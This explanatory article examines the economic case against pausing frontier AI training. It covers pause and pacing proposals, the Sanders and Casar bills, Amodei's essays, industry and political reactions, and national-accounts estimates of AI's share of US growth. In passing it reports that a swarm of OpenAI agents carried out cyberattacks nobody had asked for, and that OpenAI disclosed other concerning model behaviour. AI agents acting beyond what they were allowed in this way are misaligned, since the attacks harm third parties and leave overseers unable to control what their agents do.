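# The economic case against pausing AI development

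## What a pause would stop, and the three economic claims against it

The economic case against pausing AI development is a set of arguments against halting, even temporarily, the training of AI models more capable than existing ones. Company executives, investors and politicians who make the case argue that spending on AI sustains economic growth, that better AI will make workers and firms more productive, and that a country that pauses will fall behind others that continue. Supporters of a pause fear that developers will lose control of their systems, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse them, and they want time to prevent this.

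A large AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a vast set of numbers called weights. In training, a company sets the weights by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips, often for months. The longest stage is usually pretraining. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular work. The company can then run the model for customers, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

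### Four measures

Public debate often confuses four measures. A pause halts the training of models more capable than today's, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing, or a slowdown, lets training continue but limits how fast capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. A limit on release or use bars companies from selling certain models, or customers from using them. A data center moratorium stops construction of the large buildings that house AI chips. In the table, capital spending means what firms spend on lasting assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply.

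| Measure | What goes on regardless | Spending it touches | Benefits it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training | Sale and use of existing models | Training runs and research staff at once; capital spending later, if investors had counted on better models | Gains that only better models would bring |
| Pacing | Training, sale and use | The same spending, over a longer period | The same gains, later |
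| Limit on release or use | Training, unless the law also forbids it | Customers' payments, which help to fund everything else | Gains within reach now |
| Data center moratorium | Training and use on existing machines | Capital spending, at once | Gains that need more computing capacity than exists |

The effects overlap because the same chips can often train a model and run it. A lab under a pause could use its idle training machines to serve paying customers. Under a data center moratorium, construction could stop within weeks, but a lab could still train a stronger model on the machines it already had.

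Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a moratorium of this kind in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress had passed several laws, including ones requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting against job losses and limiting what data centers add to household electricity bills. The bill does not restrict training. It would, however, ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, so chip makers would lose foreign sales as well as domestic ones. Local opposition to data centers has even less to do with research. Of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence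 Ban* reports that voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 bill

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. It did not call for a stop to AI development in general, and it urged that research turn toward making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's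 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use. The request was narrow in economic terms, but the labs did not grant it.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much broader proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026, and introduced it in the Senate and the House on September 23 and 24. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence has changed. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower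 humanity.

The pause would apply to any "advanced" system, which generally means one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so it would have no fixed end date, as Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* notes. Afterwards, companies would need federal approval for each release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

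Whether people could keep using today's models under the bill is disputed. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Del Schlangen reads the text differently in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A separate provision forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI." According to Teknófilo, the bill would require the owner of such a model to disconnect it from the internet and disable it within 30 days unless the trait was verifiably gone. On this wording, Schlangen's reading is stronger. A regulator who accepted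 the sponsors' statement would have to shut down the strongest models on sale. The economic cost would then include the loss of tools that firms already rely on, which a pause on training alone would not affect.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Sanders intends to revive the bill then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

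### Amodei's two essays

On September 12, between the announcement of the bill and its introduction, the chief executive of Anthropic published a rival plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in an incident that summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in a case that involved the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

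1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

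He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense to him because models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. He thought they would now have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

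On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. In the same essay he asked Congress to legislate on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. The pacing rule would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

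Anthropic had already acted on part of this. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and began a trial in which a new frontier model may not contribute to research on more capable successors for 14 days. Small-scale research continued, and Mynavi News reports that the company will postpone the run again if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. For a single company, pacing differs little from a pause, since Anthropic held back a frontier training run until conditions were met, and under Amodei's own proposal a regulator could order other labs to do the same. He rejects a general stop. Casar answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast," as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI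 Slowdown* reports.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Economists adjust GDP for inflation when measuring growth.

A kind of spending's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of a year's GDP growth that it accounts for, which is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. Spending that makes up 2 percent of GDP and rises by 25 percent contributes about half a point. This accounting figure does not measure how much growth would be lost without the spending, because some of the workers and money would go to other uses.

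A level effect is the percentage by which something raises GDP above what it would otherwise have been. A technology that lifts GDP by 5 percent over ten years adds about half a percentage point to growth in each of those years. Growth then returns to its old rate, and GDP stays 5 percent higher.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked.

### Three claims

The boom claim is about the present. Its premises are these:

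1. Capital spending on AI, together with purchases by people whose shares have risen in value, supplies a large part of current growth.
2. Companies and their lenders commit the money because they expect models to keep improving.
3. A halt to training would end that expectation, and no other spending would fill the gap quickly.

The conclusion is that a halt risks a recession, a broad fall in output that lasts for months. The second premise links research to construction. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* includes a version of this premise, that each new capability can help justify funding rounds, infrastructure commitments and stock offerings. This is a reporter's observation about incentives, and it does not show how much of the building would go ahead anyway to serve customers of existing models. The length of the halt also matters, because investors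 can plan around six months far more easily than around the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which ends only when a new department is ready.

People who make the productivity claim look further ahead:

1. AI lets people produce more in each hour of work, and speeds up science and medicine.
2. Models better than today's would bring much larger gains than existing ones can.
3. A halt would postpone those gains, or lose some of them for good.

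The conclusion is that a pause forgoes large benefits. In the weeks after the 2023 letter, Will Rinehart of Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity told Marketplace, for *Could pausing AI development do more harm than good?*, that workers displaced by technology almost always move into new jobs eventually and that productivity rises, though he granted that the transition is often bumpy. That history supports the first premise but has no bearing on the second. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right, GDP understates the harm of delay because it does not count the years of life that a cure adds.

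The competitiveness claim needs a premise about other people's behavior:

1. A lead in AI brings commercial and military power.
2. Whoever trains the best models holds the lead, and the lead is short.
3. Rivals would keep training.

So whoever stops gets overtaken, and someone else builds the dangerous models anyway. On the second premise, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has written that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-month halt by the United States alone could therefore use up half or all of that lead.

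Rinehart made an early form of this argument in 2023, when he warned that Chinese actors would use the pause to catch up and to deploy the technology at scale. The warning about deployment is weaker than it looks, since the pause in the letter would have left American firms free to deploy existing models too. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, replied on Marketplace that he could see no strategic objective a rival might reach with an unreliable system that could not play decent chess. His reply was fair for the models of 2023, but it no longer works for models whose agents break into other companies' computers.

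The third premise counts only against a pause that rivals do not join. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too; Sanders quotes him in the findings of the U.S. Senate data center bill. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks Amodei to say whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. An objection to that kind of pause would have to rest only on Amodei's other two grounds, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely.

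Each of the three claims starts from some version of "AI is valuable" and concludes that frontier research must not stop, which follows only with a further premise. A ban on designing new airliners would not ground existing ones. It would hurt manufacturers that had built factories for the next model, and it would hurt passengers only to the extent that the next model would have been better. For AI, the boom claim holds only if investors are paying for future models rather than for demand that existing ones already meet. The competitiveness claim holds only if national power depends more on having the newest model than on using good ones widely.

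The productivity claim leaves out the frontier-dependent share, *f*, which is the part of AI's future economic gains that would not arrive without models better than today's. If *G* is the yearly value of all those gains, a pause of *d* years postpones output worth roughly *f* × *G* × *d*. For illustration, if AI would eventually add 5 percent to GDP and two-fifths of that needed newer models, a one-year pause would cost about 2 percent of one year's GDP. If nearly all of it needed newer models, the cost would be close to 5 percent. However large *G* is, it isn't enough to estimate the cost of a pause. Someone who shows that data centers add to growth, or that chatbots help office workers, has given a reason to oppose a construction moratorium or a ban on use. To argue against a pause, they must also show that the building or the help depends on the next model.

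## Who makes the economic case, and how it has been used

No government has ordered a pause on AI training, so people have mostly used the economic case against milder measures, including Amodei's plan to pace the frontier, American state laws, European rules on hiring software, and towns' refusals to host data centers. Those who make the case disagree with one another, and some accept a slowdown as long as no law requires it.

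### The split of September 2026

Amodei published his first pacing essay on Saturday, September 12. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also trains frontier models, agreed with him the same day. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Associated Press).

Altman wrote that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring are expensive, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost." Amodei went further, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. If every American lab slows by the same amount, none of them loses customers to another. To keep China behind, he relies on limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and on better protection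 against theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman's account of the tradeoff is more accurate, because customers would still wait longer for better models even if the labs coordinated.

Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators. But he objected to a handful of companies controlling the process and wanted other countries, industries and universities to take part.

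Global markets dipped the following Monday. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, a report for Axios, Olson (2026) attributed the dip to investors weighing the effect on the world economy. AI had been one of its few dependable sources of growth that year. Olson also wrote that four leading American companies had endorsed "a potential pause." But Amodei and Altman had both said that pacing would not mean stopping, so some investors may have sold because of a halt that neither had proposed.

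President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins," according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN the same weekend that a moratorium would let China overtake the country. On Monday Trump added the economic argument, writing that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. RedState's *Trump: AI Doom Talk Mirrors Russia and Impeachment Hoaxes* (2026) reprints the post, in which his one concrete example was a Google plant that might go to Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

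Trump warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose," meaning data centers, and said that communities that resisted them would end up "backwards and poor," according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*. These are reasons to oppose a data center moratorium, and he did not argue that a training pause would stop construction.

Trump also wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. But the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, had attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction makes sense because the plan combines slower American research with tighter chip controls. Trump's objection fits a different measure, a pause by the United States alone that does nothing to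 restrain China.

His refusal did not rule out voluntary steps. On September 19 he announced an "AI Force" and promised again not to stifle the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his own embedded evaluators.

### Those who trust companies to pace themselves

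Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made the best-known case against slowing. In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, he said the industry should move as fast as it could "irrespective of anybody else," and that people expected the industry to make America as prosperous as possible. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. He treats safety as an engineering problem and believes that market pressure and existing law on product liability and computer intrusion are enough to make companies solve it.

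Huang's tone had hardened within weeks. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that when Trump telephoned Huang onstage at a technology conference to say that fear of AI was a hoax, Huang did not use the word himself. He said then that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He told CBS that nobody should ship a product before it is ready. His remaining disagreement with Amodei is over who decides when a company must wait and whether all companies should wait together.

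Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, gave nearly the same answer. He wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it can train its models safely, and that it faces "significant liability" if it causes harm. Liability is a weaker restraint than he and Huang suggest. A court can order payment only after the damage, and a company can pay no more than it owns. Existing law did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that, in the same week Huang gave his interview, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models.

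David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he had not seen their unreleased models, but that he supported the decision if the models were frightening enough to justify it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he accused the labs of wanting two things in return, a suspension of antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. He said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it.

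Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with the president's. If any American slowdown gives China the lead, a voluntary one by the two strongest American labs does so as surely as a compulsory one. Sacks would have to believe either that the lead is large enough to give some of it up, or that the labs will not really slow down. His advice also leaves out the reason Amodei gave for asking the government to help. A lab that waits alone loses customers to labs that don't, and an agreement among competitors to hold back may break the law.

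Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, predicted in November 2026 that "both utopians and the doomers" would be disappointed by AI's economic effect (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). He was speaking at the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, where he co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity. He said that regulation and weak competition slow change in health care, education and housing, which take up much of what Americans spend. Productivity and economic growth might therefore barely rise.

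Andreessen offered this as an argument against regulation, but it weakens the productivity claim against a pause. If rules in hospitals and schools hold back the gains from AI, they will also hold back the gains from a better model, so a year without one would forgo little productivity. Legal reform in those sectors would do more for growth than the next training run. Executives at the same event disputed part of his account. Health care is one of the sectors that Andreessen calls resistant to change, but the head of Providence, a large nonprofit health system, said that software that transcribes appointments already saves some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day.

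### The argument before 2026

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, put the economic case to Amodei in an August 2025 podcast interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If AI could bring growth of 10 percent a year, he asked, wasn't the biggest risk that slightly bad regulation would slow it and deprive people of a great deal of welfare?

Amodei agreed that delay costs lives, but he thought the greater risk was that AI would move too fast. Even so, he rejected a pause as impossible, partly because rival states would carry on and partly because of financial opposition. He said that when he had proposed even slight restraint, there were "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me." He wanted to accept growth of 9 percent instead of 10 as insurance against the worst outcomes.

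Giving up one percentage point of growth for safety, so that an economy grows at 9 percent a year instead of 10, leaves it about 0.9 percent smaller after one year and almost 9 percent smaller after ten. After those ten years it would still be nearly twice the size of an economy that had grown at 2 percent. Few people would refuse that trade if they accepted the 10 percent forecast and believed that the protection worked. The argument is much less useful to someone who expects AI to add only half a point to growth, because they don't have a whole point to give up.

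The remark about capital concerns political power, which makes a slowdown difficult to pass whether or not the investors are right about the cost. According to Quartz, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. By then his own company was one of the main recipients of that capital.

In November 2025, while he still worked at the White House, Sacks cited *The Wall Street Journal* and wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Nobody in power was then considering a pause. The administration was trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, most of which deal with the use of AI or the disclosure of risks. The growth figure depends on how one counts imported chips. Even if it was right, Sacks had not shown that a state disclosure law would make a company cancel a data center.

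### How Europe stopped the clock

The competitiveness argument had more success in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages. Duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were due to start in August 2025. Stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to start a year later.

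On July 3, 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, the chipmaking-equipment company ASML, and the French AI lab Mistral. They wrote that unclear and overlapping rules threatened the growth of European AI companies and every industry's ability to use AI on the scale that global competition requires. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

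The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU moved their main start date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that safety law already regulates, it moved the date to August 2028.

The executives therefore got about sixteen of the 24 months they wanted, for part of the law. Their letter was not the only cause, since the technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late and the American government was pressing Brussels to loosen its digital rules. The delay covered only the rules on use. Most of the signatories run companies that buy AI, and a bank that hesitates to adopt existing software because of a rule does forgo gains within reach. The rules closest to frontier research, which apply to the developers of the models, went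 ahead on time. Europe's experience is good evidence that the argument can postpone limits on use, but little evidence about limits on training, because the Act does not forbid training.

### Campaign money, votes and polls

In the United States the industry also took its case to voters. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's organizers warned that a patchwork of state laws would cost American jobs and help China take the lead. Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors safety rules. The industry was thus funding both sides well before the September split,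 and Brockman had funded a campaign against regulation some months before OpenAI's chief executive called for pacing.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the groups in favor of safety rules had done well, but that AI did not seem to have decided many races apart from some local contests and ballot measures. Voters had other grievances against the president's party. Roytburg noted in September that only a quarter of Americans supported the war with Iran and that gas prices had risen 44 percent since it began. The congressional results are therefore weak evidence about the economic case. The local votes on data centers tested it more directly, because voters there were offered jobs and investment and still mostly passed restrictions.

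A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which Roytburg cites, had found that 61 percent of Americans, and 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. According to Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), House Republicans responded to worry about utility bills by passing the Ratepayer Protection Act before they left to campaign. The act would have state regulators consider making data centers cover their own costs.

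An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. This is strong evidence that the economic case has not made people want faster progress. It is much weaker evidence that they support a pause, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a halt that would eliminate jobs or raise the risk of a recession.

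### Who would gain, and who is right

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake, and each side has accused the other of hiding it. Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026) reports that Huang told CBS that people who stir up fear of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons." His own interest is among the largest. He owned about 3.61 percent of Nvidia in November, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). The company was then worth around $4 trillion, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would have cut the value of his stake by roughly $14 billion.

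When CBS asked why Americans should trust him on safety, given his company's incentives, Huang answered that Nvidia's success was "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services," and that its value would shrink otherwise. This is true of failures that customers notice and blame on the product, but less true of rare disasters whose victims are not customers, since Nvidia sells the chip whether or not the lab that buys it has taken enough care. Huang also did not distinguish slower progress from unsafe progress, though a careful two-year slowdown could be very good for safety and still reduce chip orders.

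Huang also wants to sell more chips to China. The American government bars Nvidia from exporting its most advanced chips there, although Trump agreed in December 2025 to let it sell the less advanced H200 to approved customers. Huang told CBS that every chip company should "serve the world." Trump refuses a slowdown mainly because of the race with China, but selling chips to China helps it compete. Amodei, who wants American labs to slow down, would block those sales.

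Trump's holdings attracted attention after Huang resigned on November 12, following reports of two affairs, one with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. China denies the allegation. Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, and it did so on November 23 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump justified this with the economic argument, writing that the country needed Huang's leadership for the success of "the American Economy" (CityNews, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president*, 2026). He repeated the argument on December 3, the day Huang testified at a congressional hearing, calling Nvidia's chips very important to the health of the economy and to the AI race, but said he could easily change his mind about Huang (Hindustan Times, *Trump says Republicans must feel 'free' to investigate Jensen Huang and Nvidia*).

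Trump's accounts held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. According to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026), they gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on the day of Huang's return. The White House answered that independent managers make all the decisions and that neither Trump nor his family can influence them. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said that he was using his office to benefit himself. Stockton and Slade (2026) calculated in *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*, for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, that his accounts also held up to $25 million in companies that help build or lease data centers. The New Republic's *Entire Trump Family's Web of Ties to Nvidia Exposed* (2026) reports that his sons have invested in a bitcoin company controlled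 by Hut 8, a firm with an Nvidia deal for a computing complex in Texas.

These conflicts of interest are real, but they explain little of his views. Forbes puts his fortune at more than $6 billion, so the largest estimate of his one-day gain is about a quarter of one percent of it. A president who owned no shares would still have reason to fear a stock market fall before an election.

In the same episode, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on Huang's return, adding some $950 billion to its value, though no lab had trained a better model or canceled one. Investors can evidently reprice the AI industry by a huge amount for reasons unrelated to research, so a dip in share prices on one Monday in September is poor evidence of what a pause would cost.

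The accusations against Amodei concern both Anthropic's expected share sale and the rules he wants. In mid-September observers expected Anthropic to raise $100 billion in a listing that would value it at $2 trillion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies can afford the regulation he wants. It adds that METR, the evaluator he has suggested, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have said that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker was sure that Amodei was sincere but thought the plan would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

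Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Altman told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which would be an expensive gesture if it were only for show. Neither point disproves the charge that rules would protect the leading companies, because a company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it.

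The critics disagree about what the rule would do. Trump asked in his September 14 posts when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The American Conservative expects the same regulation to benefit them massively. If Trump is right, Amodei is arguing against his own interest, which makes his warning more credible. If the magazine is right, frontier labs would come through a slowdown well, the boom is in less danger than Trump suggests, and the harm would fall on new competitors.

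A speaker's financial interest matters most when the public has to take the speaker's word. Only the labs have seen their unreleased models, as Sacks admitted, and only their managers know which data centers they would cancel if training stopped. On both subjects, an outside evaluator's findings or a published contract deserves more weight than a statement from an executive who profits from the answer.

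Who makes a claim matters much less when others can check it. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece against pacing, argues that the case for restricting AI must rest on evidence. It says the résumé and connections of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, can't settle the matter. By the same rule, Huang's and Trump's claims shouldn't be dismissed because of who made them. Whether AI supplies half of American growth can be checked against the government's published accounts of spending and imports.

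## What the national accounts show about AI investment and growth

Economists using the same government data have estimated AI's share of recent American growth at anywhere from "basically zero" to 92 percent. Sacks's figure of one half is near the middle. The government publishes no separate figure for AI, so economists have to choose which kinds of spending to count. Their estimates differ mostly because of that choice, how they treat imports, and which period they cover.

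### How imported servers enter GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other items include foreign goods, while GDP measures only what the country produces. If an American company pays $4 million for a rack of servers from Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $4 million and GDP stays the same. If it pays a local contractor $4 million to put up a building, GDP rises by $4 million.

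Computing equipment makes up most of a data center's cost, and most of that equipment is imported. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and much of the server assembly happens outside the United States. AI-related goods rose from 15 percent of all American imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

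Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, worked through the sums for the whole boom in November 2026. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, took spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction and measured how far it had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. By the third quarter of 2026 the excess came to 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $440 billion a year.
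2. Companies import close to 90 percent of the computers and 80 percent of the communications equipment, but only about 10 percent of what goes into construction. Furman therefore assumed that 75 percent of the excess went abroad, which is about 1 percent of GDP.
3. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP, or $110 billion a year, as extra American production.

The excess built up over a little more than two years, so the domestic part added roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, while the economy grew a little over 2 percent a year.

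Companies record imported servers as investment, so counting only the imports understates AI's contribution to growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, reported that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding growth back. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, compared the imports with the investment for the same quarter and found that they were about equal, which means that the imports offset the investment instead of reducing growth.

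The import adjustment may also remove too much. The price of an Nvidia chip from Taiwan includes a large payment for American design work. That payment should count as an American export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may not fully record it. Goldman Sachs analysts tried to correct for such gaps in 2025 and estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to the economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). Even the larger sum amounts to only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

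### Why the estimates run from zero to 92 percent

Furman also produced the highest estimate. He calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of GDP growth (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). He didn't subtract imports. Total growth was also unusually low, because GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second. Growth averaged 1.6 percent, so a contribution of about 1.5 points was nearly all of it. In the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 4.3 percent, the same contribution would have been about a third of growth.

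The choice of categories matters nearly as much. Information processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, as Knightley (2026), an economist at the Dutch bank ING, points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Knightley used the same data to calculate AI's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. The broadest definition gave 50.2 percent, counting only computers and software gave 44 percent, and then subtracting net imports of computers and chips gave 36 percent. The data therefore support the claim that AI supplies half of growth only if AI investment includes equipment such as photocopiers and imports are not subtracted.

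In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis compared the present boom with that of the late 1990s and attributed 39 percent of US growth to AI. They counted information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction, according to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) gives the 39 percent as a figure for the third quarter of 2025 alone, which is hard to believe. The economy grew at a rate of 4.3 percent in that quarter, so AI would have had to contribute 1.7 points, but equipment and software together added only about a quarter of a point. The figure fits the first three quarters of the year taken together, when growth averaged 2.5 percent and 39 percent of it would be about one point.

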